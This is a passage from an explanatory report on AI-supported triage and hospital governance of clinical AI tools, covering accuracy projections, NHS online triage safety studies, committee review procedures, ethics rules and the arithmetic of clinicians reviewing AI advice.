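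The reviewers' model projects 12 to 38 fewer missed patients per 10,000 and 45 to 120 more false escalations, in which staff rush to someone who turns out not to be critically ill. No hospital has counted these patients. The projections depend on the thresholds and on how common critical illness is. When a study did not report how common it was, the reviewers had to assume a rate, typically 5% to 10% of visits. At 5%, 500 of the 10,000 patients would be critically ill, so sensitivity would have to rise by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points to prevent 12 to 38 misses.

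A department with 200 visits a day would see 10,000 patients in 50 days. On these projections, it would miss one fewer critically ill patient every one to four days and deal with between one and two and a half extra false escalations a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which ends of the ranges go together. Nearly every department would accept 45 extra false escalations to catch 38 more critically ill patients. If it took 120 to catch 12, the ratio would be 10 to 1, and a department willing to accept at most five false escalations per extra patient caught should refuse. The reviewers also projected lower costs, but they assumed that a missed case costs more than a false escalation, and the projected saving depends on how much more.

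Taylor's results differ from the projection in one respect. Nurses in Taylor's study caught more of the critically ill while placing a smaller share of patients in the top levels, whereas in the projection, catching more of them also means more false escalations. Both outcomes are possible, because a better model can be set to catch more critically ill patients, raise fewer false alarms, or do a little of each.

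*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits in a randomised study from Istanbul. The study assigned 18,000 adults at one hospital to triage with the ESI, the Manchester scale or software from the company Infermedica. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the software than with the Manchester scale, and 4.4% of patients had complications, compared with 10.3%. Kaiser's early warning programme, which included new nurses and new rescue procedures, was associated with 16% fewer deaths on a different measure. It would be surprising if a change in sorting alone did so much more, and the study has a single author, so other hospitals should repeat it before anyone relies on its numbers.

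### A correct diagnosis is not a place in the queue

News coverage of AI in emergency medicine in 2026 was mostly about diagnosis. A Boston team gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, the records of 76 emergency patients and compared its diagnoses with those of two internal medicine physicians. Fortune (2026) reports that two other physicians judged the answers without knowing which came from the AI. According to epocrates, the model's diagnosis at the triage stage was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. The team's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), called for trials with patients in real time. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, team member Adam Rodman suggests triage as one of two promising uses.

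The test did not measure triage, though. A man with an obviously broken wrist is easy to diagnose, and he can wait. A woman with burning chest pain probably has acid reflux, but there might be a 3% chance that her aorta is tearing. If a doctor diagnoses reflux in a hundred such women, 97 of the diagnoses will be right, but sending all hundred back to the waiting room will leave three of them in mortal danger. A triage nurse has to consider the worst illness that the symptoms could plausibly mean and what an hour's delay would do, then compare the woman with everyone else in the room. A language model might do this well too, but a study would have to test it on that task to find out.

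### Online requests to NHS general practice

Patients increasingly make first contact with the English health service through an online form. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* that patients sent general practices 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. The systems that handle these requests increasingly use AI to route them before a clinician is involved. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* explains that the information patients submit helps staff rank them by urgency and helps direct each patient to the right place.

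A practice may use the software only to reorder a list that a doctor then reads from top to bottom, or it may let the software offer appointments or direct patients to other services. For example, Grace, who is 58, writes on a Friday evening that she has been tired since yesterday and has "a bit of indigestion". If the software classes this as routine and offers her an appointment in nine days, she may well accept, since she does not think it is serious. A nurse who met her might have noticed that she was grey and sweating, or asked whether her jaw hurt.

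The second job, routing, can also determine how long someone waits, even if the software never assigns an urgency level. A message about a new symptom that goes to the repeat-prescription inbox will wait for whoever handles prescriptions, and that person may not recognise it as urgent. Referrals carry a similar risk when software picks the clinic, because a patient in the wrong specialist's queue has to start again in another.

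There is little evidence on how safe such tools are in practice. Alamoudi and colleagues looked for studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care and found four, from Finland, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. All four tested fixed rules or decision trees rather than machine learning or language models, so practices that buy newer products cannot rely on these results.

The Finnish study is the largest with a comparison against a clinician. It tested Omaolo, an online symptom checker, on 877 patients at 18 health centres, and a nurse assessed each patient as well. Its main result was that 97.6% of Omaolo's assessments were safe, but the parts of that figure deserve a look. (Two of the rows come from subtraction.)

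| Omaolo's urgency compared with the nurse's | Patients | Counted as safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 471 (53.7%) | Yes |
| More urgent | 255 (29.1%) | Yes |
| Less urgent, within the study's limit | 130 (14.8%) | Yes |
| Less urgent, beyond the limit | 21 (2.4%) | No |

Omaolo and the nurse agreed on just over half of the patients, and Omaolo gave 151 people, about one in six, a lower urgency than the nurse did. The researchers counted an assessment as unsafe only if the nurse considered the case urgent and Omaolo did not, which happened 21 times. They reviewed each of these assessments and concluded that none had compromised a patient's safety. This is somewhat reassuring, but the patients had come to a health centre, where a nurse assessed them whatever the software advised. The study therefore could not show what would have happened to the 21 if they had been at home with only Omaolo's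 advice.

The Dutch study tested an app called *Should I see a doctor?*, which tells people whether to telephone. It compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of its 4,456 respondents. The nurse rated 14 of the 126 cases as more urgent than the app did, although none had life-threatening symptoms. The American study instead looked at who went to an emergency department within two days of using a COVID-19 tool. The tool had not advised emergency care for two of 16 such patients. A practice could copy this method without asking a nurse to repeat every assessment, but the method would miss patients who did not seek help.

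Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and found that 91% of assessments were safe, but the confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%, too wide to be much help to a practice choosing a product. None of the four studies analysed whether the tools made more mistakes with particular groups of patients. Three mentioned that people who are less used to computers might struggle, but none measured it. Differences between patients directly affect safety when requests are written, because someone who has trouble describing pain in English gives the software less information, and there may be nobody to ask a follow-up question.

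DECIDE, a publicly funded research centre run by the University of Oxford and RAND Europe, is evaluating the NHS's use of AI at first contact. RAND states that some parts of the NHS have begun to use AI in this way, but that little is known about how they do it or how well it works. The team is asking which products and suppliers are in use, how practices monitor them, how they affect access and fairness, and how triage in general practice could be joined to the NHS App without creating new safety risks. It also aims to advise practices on when to keep using a tool and when to stop. RAND's description of the project does not yet include results.

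### Who could notice the mistake

There are more chances to discover an error about a patient when an emergency nurse makes it than when an online form does.

| | Emergency department with a proposed level | Online request that software sorts first |
|---|---|---|
| Who has seen the patient | The triage nurse | Possibly nobody |
| What the decision is based on | The data, plus how the patient looks and answers | What the patient typed or ticked |
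| If nobody intervenes | The patient still needs a level from the nurse | The software's urgency stands |
| If the urgency is too low | Staff may see the patient get worse in the waiting room | The patient has to realise it and make contact again |

The last row matters most for Grace. In a waiting room, a nurse walking past could have corrected the first decision, but at home only Grace can correct it, and the answer she received has given her a reason not to. The American care-management score similarly never brought patients below its cut-off to a doctor's attention, but Grace's danger may be hours away.

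The most direct safeguard is for a clinician to read every request on the day it arrives and to use the software's ranking only to decide what to read first. A ranking error then delays a patient by hours rather than days. If reading took two minutes each, 8.3 million requests would take about 277,000 hours a month, the work of some 1,700 full-time staff across England. That much staff time is expensive, but practices may already spend much of it, and it would be wasted only if the software could safely replace the reading.

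Practices that let software decide alone would need other protections. The form could start with questions about a few dangerous symptoms, such as chest pain, and direct anyone who ticks one to emergency care. The software could pass requests it cannot classify to a person instead of treating them as routine. In its reply, the practice could tell Grace that no clinician has read her message and which changes mean she should phone at once. People who cannot use the form would need another way to contact the practice.

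Practices could also spot-check low ratings, as Kaiser could do with its dismissed alerts, but they would need a fairly large sample. If 1% of low ratings are dangerously wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* low-rated requests is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 39% for 50 requests and 95% for 300.

Software-first triage has some advantages over telephone queues, which also lose patients. Someone who gives up after 40 minutes on hold leaves no description of their symptoms for anyone to check, and receptionists who do answer are usually not clinicians. An online form keeps a record, and a good ranking could move a frightening message from the bottom of Friday's list to the top. The benefit depends on the practice having someone to read the message. Even at an under-triage rate of 2%, the lowest in the four studies, software that sorted only a tenth of England's monthly requests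 would rank more than 16,000 of them too low.

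## Hospital committees that approve, monitor and withdraw AI tools

Several large hospitals have published their procedures for reviewing AI, but little is known about how English general practices check triage software before they use it. The hospitals rely on an AI governance committee, which approves, monitors and withdraws AI tools. When a committee rejects a tool or chooses its alert threshold, it decides which recommendations the hospital's clinicians see.

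Suppose Priya Nair leads the rapid response nurses at a 400-bed American hospital. She wants to buy an alert that predicts which ward patients will die or need intensive care within 12 hours. The tool would go through several stages, from intake of her request to withdrawal from use, and hospitals differ in which stages they have worked out in the most detail.

### Intake and the competition for money

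At Duke, Nair would first register the alert with Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, which reviews clinical algorithms there. According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, staff must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including sets of rules that clinicians wrote. Without this requirement, a simple points score could go unreviewed even though it can decide who gets attention first, just as a neural network can. The programme covered 52 models by 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

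Stanford Health Care's data science team assesses every AI system that staff propose to deploy. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable AI models. Nair would explain what problem the alert solves, how staff would use its output and what the alternatives are. The team would then simulate the benefit, project the cost, and interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives about possible ethical conflicts. An executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders reads the reports at a monthly meeting and recommends which tools should advance.

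The first six assessments had these results:

| Proposed tool | Patients affected a year | Projected finances | Moving ahead by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better documentation and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Self-sustaining | Yes |
| Screening for narrowed arteries in the limbs | About 1,400 | Self-sustaining | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Self-sustaining | No |
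| Finding sepsis that begins in hospital | About 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Spotting heart attacks in the emergency department | About 150 | Needs outside support | No |

The three tools that needed outside support were all meant to find patients at risk of an emergency, and none advanced. The heart attack tool did not advance because it would have affected too few people to justify its cost. Stanford does not require a tool to pay for itself, but both tools that advanced were expected to. Ethics reviewers noted that one of these, the billing tool, could raise what patients pay.

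The money may well do more good elsewhere, but the number of patients affected is a poor way to judge that. Someone with an undetected heart attack has far more at stake than someone whose record gets a more accurate billing code. The committee was choosing between groups of patients before any model ranked individuals, and Nair's alert would face the same competition for funding.

### Risk tier

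Because a committee with dozens of AI tools cannot examine them all equally closely, many committees sort them by risk. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry group, publishes a checklist in which one named person reports the evidence about a tool and another reviews it. CHAI (2025) bases the clinical risk level on a four-level international framework for medical software. The level depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output leads to action.

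Nair's alert is at the third level because it concerns critically ill patients and guides what staff check next. The same model could reach the fourth level if her protocol required nurses to start a treatment as soon as the alert sounded, as the sepsis protocol in Nevada reportedly did with fluids. The committee therefore needs to see the protocol before it chooses a tier, and to review the tier if the protocol changes.

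### Testing on the hospital's own records

The next stage is to run the model on past patients at Nair's hospital, where it may do much worse than the vendor reports. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used set of chest X-rays in which 80% of the images showing a collapsed lung were taken after doctors had inserted a chest tube. A model trained on those images could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and would then miss the untreated patients, who most need treatment.

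Regulatory approval gives only limited reassurance about an AI tool. In a study of 100 AI products with the European safety mark, 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence and only 18 had shown an effect on patient care. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and describes the clinical AI board for the radiology department at Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England. The board scores each product on performance, legal standing, cost and ethics, and uses the total to choose which ones to examine in detail. It has not yet settled on standard pass marks for performance.

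The committee should also check whether the alert works equally well for different groups of patients, which is often difficult. Suppose Nair's hospital tests the alert on 10,000 past stays, in which 400 patients deteriorated, and it catches 200 of them, or 50%. Forty of the 400 spoke little English, and the alert catches 14 of those, or 35%, perhaps because staff had recorded fewer of their symptoms. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%, so the committee can't tell whether the alert works much worse for them or almost as well as it does for everyone else. The committee could pool data with other hospitals, or launch the alert and track its results for these patients separately.

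### The silent trial

Past records can mislead even when the analysis is careful. A stored blood result may be timestamped when a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it 90 minutes later. A model tested on those records would then use information it would not yet have had on the ward. A silent trial, like Mass General Brigham's test of Epic's second sepsis model, would reveal the problem because it uses live data.

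Duke tests AI tools in a separate phase between development and clinical use, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. At Stanford, the team uses a silent trial to check whether the live data and the model's scores resemble those in the historical test, and whether either changes over time. Leeds has built a "sandbox", a computer system separate from the clinical one, where staff can compare several vendors' products on scans without patients' names before connecting any of them to the department's own system.

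During a silent trial, the model may flag a patient whom the ward believes to be well. If analysts say nothing and the patient dies, the family may ask why nobody passed on the warning. If they phone the ward, they are acting on a score that nobody has yet shown to be reliable, and the trial is no longer silent. Analysts can largely avoid this dilemma by reading the scores days later, in batches. Otherwise, the committee should decide before the trial which findings, if any, analysts must report.

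A silent trial also can't show what staff will do with an alert. Nurses might ignore it, or trust it so much that they check other patients less often.

### Approving the threshold and the recipients

Once the committee knows roughly how many alerts the ward would get, it can compare that number with the staff available. Stanford's simulation software makes this comparison by including limits on staff time, which ordinary accuracy figures leave out.

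Suppose Nair's nurses can visit six extra patients a day. At the vendor's default threshold, the alert flags 14 patients a day, 3 of whom will deteriorate. If the nurses answer alerts in the order they arrive, they reach 6 of the 14 and can expect to find

3 × 6/14 = 1.3 deteriorating patients a day

At a higher threshold, the alert flags 6 patients, 2 of whom will deteriorate, and the nurses reach both. This threshold helps more patients than the default until the nurses can make about ten visits a day, when the default would reach slightly more (3 × 10/14 = 2.1). A committee that approves a threshold without knowing how many visits the nurses can make could easily choose the wrong one.

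Nair's own team would receive the alerts, which might save the ward nurses some interruptions. The committee should record who receives the alerts and the threshold, because a later manager might send the same alerts to every nurse's phone without realising that this changes what the committee approved. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists documents that support an application, including a fact sheet that the tool's users can open. Applicants also document any change to the recommended thresholds or to the decisions the tool supports, since such a change can affect how regulators treat the tool.

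### Launch, monitoring and withdrawal

Stanford calls the next phase a "loud" deployment, in which staff see the output and act on it. Its assessors may recommend introducing the tool in randomly chosen units, so that the hospital can compare them with the others. Before this phase begins, Stanford names three owners for the tool: a representative of the clinical service, someone responsible for the budget and someone responsible for the software.

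The monitoring plan sets how often staff will check the model's accuracy, clinicians' adherence to the protocol and patients' outcomes. Leeds is setting up a monitoring service to detect drift, which is a decline in performance as patients, seasons or scanning methods change. The service will initially cover chest X-ray products.

An effective alert can appear less accurate after launch because staff prevent some of the deteriorations it predicts. Suppose that 40 of every 100 flagged patients deteriorated during the silent trial. After launch, nurses reach flagged patients early and prevent 15 deteriorations per 100, so the measured positive predictive value falls from 40% to 25%. A committee that watches only this figure might raise the threshold or withdraw the alert. It would do better to have a clinician read a sample of flagged patients' records and judge how many needed urgent treatment,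 whether or not they went on to intensive care.

Stanford's plan also covers how to update or retire a model, and may set a minimum performance below which the model is retrained. Hospitals have published little about withdrawing tools that performed badly. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the process at the University of Wisconsin's health system, which covers models for sepsis and deterioration. That process had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. But retiring a tool there means removing it because it is no longer needed, not because it made errors.

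Nair's committee could agree on a stopping rule before the launch, when nobody has yet grown attached to the alert. It could also name someone who may suspend the alert at night, since a committee that meets monthly can't respond in time if a software fault flags every patient on a ward.

### Who sits on the committees

At CommonSpirit Health, an American system with 150 hospitals and 260 active AI tools, a committee of 25 people from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance decides which tools to approve and which to withdraw. *Avoiding Missteps*, an American Hospital Association article about a session at its leadership summit, reports that the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI and dropped the vendor of a note-taking tool that could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data.

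| Body | Members | Nurses | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford executive committee | Hospital and medical school leaders | Not specified | Assessors interview patient representatives beforehand |
| Duke ABCDS committee | 14 people from medicine, nursing, statistics, law, regulation and innovation | Two | None listed |
| Leeds radiology AI board | Radiologists, radiographers, other doctors, scientists, managers, IT and governance staff | None listed | A linked group of ten advises the board |
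| CommonSpirit committee | 25 people from five fields | Not specified | Not specified |

Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists two nurses on Duke's committee, the health system's chief nursing information officer and a professor of nursing. Both are senior and probably understand a ward's work, but neither would answer Nair's alerts on a night shift.

The Liver Advisory Group publishes who has a vote, but these four accounts of hospital committees do not give voting rules, so it is unclear whether members vote at all or whether a nurse could be outvoted on a nursing matter. In practice, senior leaders seem to hold the power to stop a tool. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) reports that Stanford's top executives attend the committees instead of sending deputies. Their attendance gives a refusal authority,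 but it may also make a nurse or junior doctor less willing to criticise a project that an executive supports.

Leeds gives patients the most developed role. The ten members of its patient group differ in age, ethnicity, religion and experience of illness, and some took part in the workshop where the board chose its priorities. The group raised the issue of sharing data with companies and helped make a public video about AI. Cairns and colleagues did not measure whether the group changed any particular decision. At Stanford, researchers have a $1 million award to develop a more patient-centred ethical review, according to Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*.

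A patient on Nair's committee could help it choose between finding 2 patients with 6 alerts and finding 3 with 14. That choice depends partly on how much nursing time each extra rescue is worth, and former ward patients have experienced both missed deterioration and the absence of a nurse.

Refusals are some evidence that a committee has power, but they are hard to interpret. The committee at UC Davis approved 14 of the first 20 models it evaluated, some on condition that a pilot succeeded, according to UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee*. A high approval rate could mean that the committee is lenient, or that staff know its standards and don't submit weak proposals.

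### Research or quality improvement

A research ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. It is separate from an AI governance committee. Whether Nair's alert needs IRB approval depends mainly on why the hospital is using it.

The Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Nair's hospital is normally doing quality improvement if it switches on the alert to help its own patients and tracks the results to improve its own care. Assigning wards at random to learn whether such alerts save lives in hospitals generally would be research. Some projects are both. According to federal guidance, an intention to publish does not by itself turn quality improvement into research.

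Research under the Common Rule usually needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB) with at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Patients must give informed consent unless the IRB waives it. The IRB can do so only if it finds that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that the study could not practicably be done without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm patients' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also inform patients afterwards. The rule covers research with federal funding, though many universities apply it more widely. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for studies of medical devices.

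The Common Rule requires none of this for quality improvement. Privacy law and the hospital's own policies still apply, and the AI governance committee is therefore the main check on a tool introduced this way. No federal rule requires that committee to include someone from outside the hospital.

As a result, a hospital can face an ethics review if it gives Nair's alert to half its wards at random to find out whether it works, but avoid one if it gives the alert to all its wards at once, even though this exposes twice as many patients and the hospital learns less. The usual defence is that research partly serves other people's interests, so its subjects deserve independent protection. That reason for reviewing research carefully doesn't justify reviewing untested routine use less carefully.

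Some hospitals link research ethics review with their AI committee's review. Duke's committee may require an approved IRB protocol before a tool goes into clinical use, and the IRB's executive director helps lead the committee's regulatory subcommittee. At Leeds, research ethics approval covers the use of past scans to develop and test products, while the AI board oversees their adoption.

The classification can matter a great deal in Belgium too, although the rules there are different. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, built an assistant that uses a large language model to search and summarise patients' records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports that the ethics committee classed the project as a "practice study", so the hospital could use the assistant in live care without a formal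 clinical trial protocol. The hospital's medical leadership then authorised it. The developers also carried out a data protection assessment and notified the national medicines agency that the assistant was a medical device made in-house.

The developers describe the assistant as optional and non-interventional, but about a quarter of the 482 conversations in the one-month pilot began with a request for possible diagnoses. In one, a doctor asked why a patient's oxygen level had fallen, and the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered and then decided to rule out. This probably helped the patient, but it also means that the assistant influenced which tests the patient got. The hospital later extended the assistant to 1,028 users. The study measured how much they used it and deliberately did not measure what happened to patients.

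### The Pennsylvania trial

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran a research study of a model that predicts death. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) wanted cancer doctors to talk more often with seriously ill patients about their goals and wishes. These conversations often come too late or never take place.

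The model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. A weekly email compared each clinician's number of recorded conversations with their colleagues' and listed up to six patients with appointments the following week whose risk was at least 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient.

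The trial lasted 20 weeks in 2019 and involved 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, but in random order. The researchers divided the clinics into eight groups and introduced the intervention at four different times, using the clinics still waiting as the comparison.

| | Before the intervention | With the intervention |
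|---|---|---|
| Conversations, all patient visits | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Conversations, visits by high-risk patients | 3.6% | 15.2% |

The rate of recorded conversations among high-risk patients roughly quadrupled, but about 85% of their visits still included none, so clinicians evidently felt free to ignore the prompts. The trial tested the list, the comparison with colleagues and the text messages together, so it can't show how much the prediction contributed. In the team's longer follow-up, published in 2023, the share of patients who died having received cancer drugs near the end of life was 7.5% with the intervention and 10.4% without it. The follow-up found no clear effect on hospice use or deaths in hospital.

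The cap on names affected priority as much as the threshold did. A clinician with ten patients above 10% would see at most six listed, and the others would depend on the clinician's own judgement. The cap kept the list short enough to read, but it also made a patient's chance of a prompt depend partly on how many other very ill people had appointments that week.

The IRB waived consent, so the researchers used patients' predicted risk of death in this way without asking them. The waiver is fairly easy to defend because good cancer care already includes such conversations, clinicians could decline any prompt, and asking every patient for permission could have started the conversation that the trial was meant to study.

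Whether to tell patients about the prediction is a separate question from whether to ask their consent. The argument for telling them is that the prediction concerns their own death and may be the reason their doctor has raised a painful subject. A patient who found out later might feel that the doctor had hidden something. But nine in ten patients with a 10% risk of dying within six months will live longer than that. A doctor who opens with the prediction could frighten someone who never wanted a number, and the conversation might turn to the software instead of the patient's wishes.

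The clinic could reasonably tell all its patients that it uses software to help decide when to offer these conversations. Doctors would answer questions honestly and give the estimate to patients who want it. A general notice on its own is easy to miss. Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* tells the public that a governance group assesses every new AI tool before the hospital adopts it, but a patient who reads this won't learn whether a model has ever scored them.

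### How many hospitals test their tools

Stanford and Duke have unusual resources. Hussein and colleagues write that most American hospitals use predictive models, but only half check them for bias and two-thirds for accuracy. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues report slightly lower figures from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of the hospitals that used such models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. Wealthier hospitals and those that built their own models were more likely to have done these tests.

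These are hospitals' own reports, and a hospital could answer yes after one brief check. An accuracy test can also miss a badly chosen target, as it would have with the care-management score that predicted cost. Hospitals that buy a finished product and have few staff to question it are the least likely to test.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. According to Hussein and colleagues, the guidance emphasises governance teams from several disciplines and closer attention to riskier tools.

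The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation by ignoring it. It may still influence hospitals considerably, because they pay attention to the organisation that inspects them. Confidential incident reports could be especially useful. One hospital might see only two strange failures of Nair's alert in a year and dismiss both, but 50 hospitals pooling their reports would see a pattern.

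### Approving the tool without seeing the alert

In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) point out that governance of clinical decision support determines which rules a hospital approves but does not judge each case in which a rule fires. Their co-author Nicoleta Economou has directed Duke's ABCDS programme. A committee might approve Nair's alert because it is right often enough, but the alert could still be badly wrong about the woman in bed 12.

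Wu and colleagues propose separate software that checks every action an AI assistant proposes against the hospital's written rules before the action is carried out. The software can approve the action, send it back for revision, block it or refer it to a person, and it records the reason. They have tested it on stored records, using the task of arranging nursing home places as the main example, but not in live care.

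Such a check could catch some errors in a protocol. For example, a rule against automatic fluids for patients on dialysis would have stopped the order that the nurse Adam Hart refused in Nevada. But the check could not establish whether the woman in bed 12 is deteriorating, because the hospital has no written rule that settles this, so somebody has to examine her. The committee can at least ask to see a few individual cases each month, including missed ones, instead of relying only on averages.

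### Hospitals without a data science team

Most published advice assumes a hospital with resources like Stanford's. Stanford's data science team can complete about one assessment a month and aims to get three to five tools into use each year. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into a hospital's work costs over $200,000. A 40-bed rural hospital may have no data scientist. It would also have too few patients for the subgroup check, since a hospital a tenth the size of Nair's might find only four deteriorations among patients who speak little English. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) counts this difference in capacity among the four main gaps in American regulation of hospital AI.

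Hussein and colleagues respond with a five-level scale, so that each hospital can aim for the standard its resources allow. This is more useful than telling every hospital to copy Duke, but a bad alert is just as dangerous to patients at a small hospital, and a lower standard does not protect them. A small hospital could instead refuse high-risk tools it cannot monitor, or review tools jointly with other hospitals.

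A group of hospitals could jointly test a model's accuracy, check its target variable and negotiate with the vendor, but each hospital would still have to set its own threshold. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch the same share of cases.

A hospital may not need a new committee either. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, added responsibility for AI to the duties of its existing board committees. Teams from several departments approve or reject proposals in their own field, and aim to do so within 30 days of the first idea. That would leave little time for a silent trial of an alert like Nair's.

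### Products that change after approval

A vendor may change a model after the committee has approved it, as OpenAI could with the model behind Penda's AI Consult. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the version in use and reassess a tool when its version, its input data or the staff's workflow changes. The hospital needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates, or it will not know when the model has changed.

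The Brussels hospital runs its language model on its own computers, so the hospital decides when to change the model. Staff test a new model on standard tasks, then a group of doctors from several specialties uses it in real work for a set period. The hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to release the model to everyone or reject it. One weakness is that clinicians seldom comment. In the pilot, they rated only 47 of 815 eligible answers.

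Automatic tests do not rely on anyone's willingness to comment. *AEGIS* describes a system that its developers tested on a sepsis model. A new version of the model must stay above a minimum level of performance, and the software also compares it with a fixed reference. A version that passes the minimum but falls below the reference goes to clinicians for review. The fixed reference matters because comparing each version only with the previous one could pass ten updates in a row that each made the model slightly worse.

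*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of seven versions of a note-taking tool on 823 cases. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. Doctors spent 919 hours writing the marking criteria, after which each new version cost about $3,600 to test. The biggest change in quality came when the company switched to newer underlying language models, which raised the median score from about 84% to 95%. A later switch could lower quality by as much, and a hospital that had approved the old version would know little about the new one. The criteria need writing only once, so it would make sense for many hospitals to share that work.

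### Responsibility that nobody holds

In a committee of 25, everyone can assume that someone else is monitoring the tool. The vendor can say that the hospital approved the alert, the committee can say that clinicians were free to override it, and the clinicians can say that they followed an approved protocol. Stanford's chief information officer often says that the hospital has no chief AI officer because making AI work is not one person's job. That encourages many people to take part, but it doesn't establish whom a nurse should call with a concern.

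*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* calls for a named clinical owner as well as an oversight body. Stanford's three owners partly meet this recommendation, provided the hospital makes clear which of them acts when financial, software and patient safety concerns conflict. If Nair's alert misses three patients in a week, the budget owner has no reason to notice, and the software owner may find the software running normally.

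Nair would be the natural clinical owner, since her nurses answer the alerts. But she also asked for the alert, so she may be slow to admit that it is failing. The committee could let her suspend it at once but have the quality department report its results, so that others can stop it without her agreement. Kaiser's oversight committee has a similar advantage, because it receives data from 21 hospitals and can notice a problem that staff at one of them have come to accept.

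A named owner also needs time and authority. A nurse manager who is given the role on top of a full-time job, with no data analyst and no right to change the alert's threshold, would mostly be someone to blame. Nair's hospital would have to give her a few paid hours a week for the work and a monthly report on the alert's errors, and let her turn the alert off without asking the executive who bought it.

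## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong AI advice

A hospital committee can approve an imperfect alert partly because it expects clinicians to catch the mistakes. How well this works depends on how often clinicians correct the AI when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model is correct for 90% of patients, and a clinician who reviews its output corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs. Among 1,000 patients, the model is correct for 900, and the clinician wrongly overturns 45 of those. The model is wrong for the other 100, and the clinician corrects 40. The final decisions are correct for 855 + 40 = 895 patients, or 89.5%, slightly fewer than with the model alone.

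Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *k* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the clinician overturns. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*k*

Review improves on the model when this exceeds *a*, which simplifies to

*k* / *w* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

When a model is 90% accurate, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of errors they correct is more than nine times the share of correct outputs they overturn. The clinician in the example falls short, with a ratio of eight. The ratio must exceed 19 at 95% accuracy, but only 2.3 at 70%. A reviewer who improves on a weak model's results can therefore worsen a better model's results with the same skill.

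The rule compares the clinician and model together with the model alone. A clinician who would be right about 80% of these patients unaided still does much better with the model. The rule also counts all mistakes equally, which is often wrong in triage. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless check, a nurse who only raises patients' urgency needs a ratio of just 0.9.

### Following wrong advice

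Automation bias can produce two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. Clinicians make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the software gave no prompt. Most experiments test only errors of commission.

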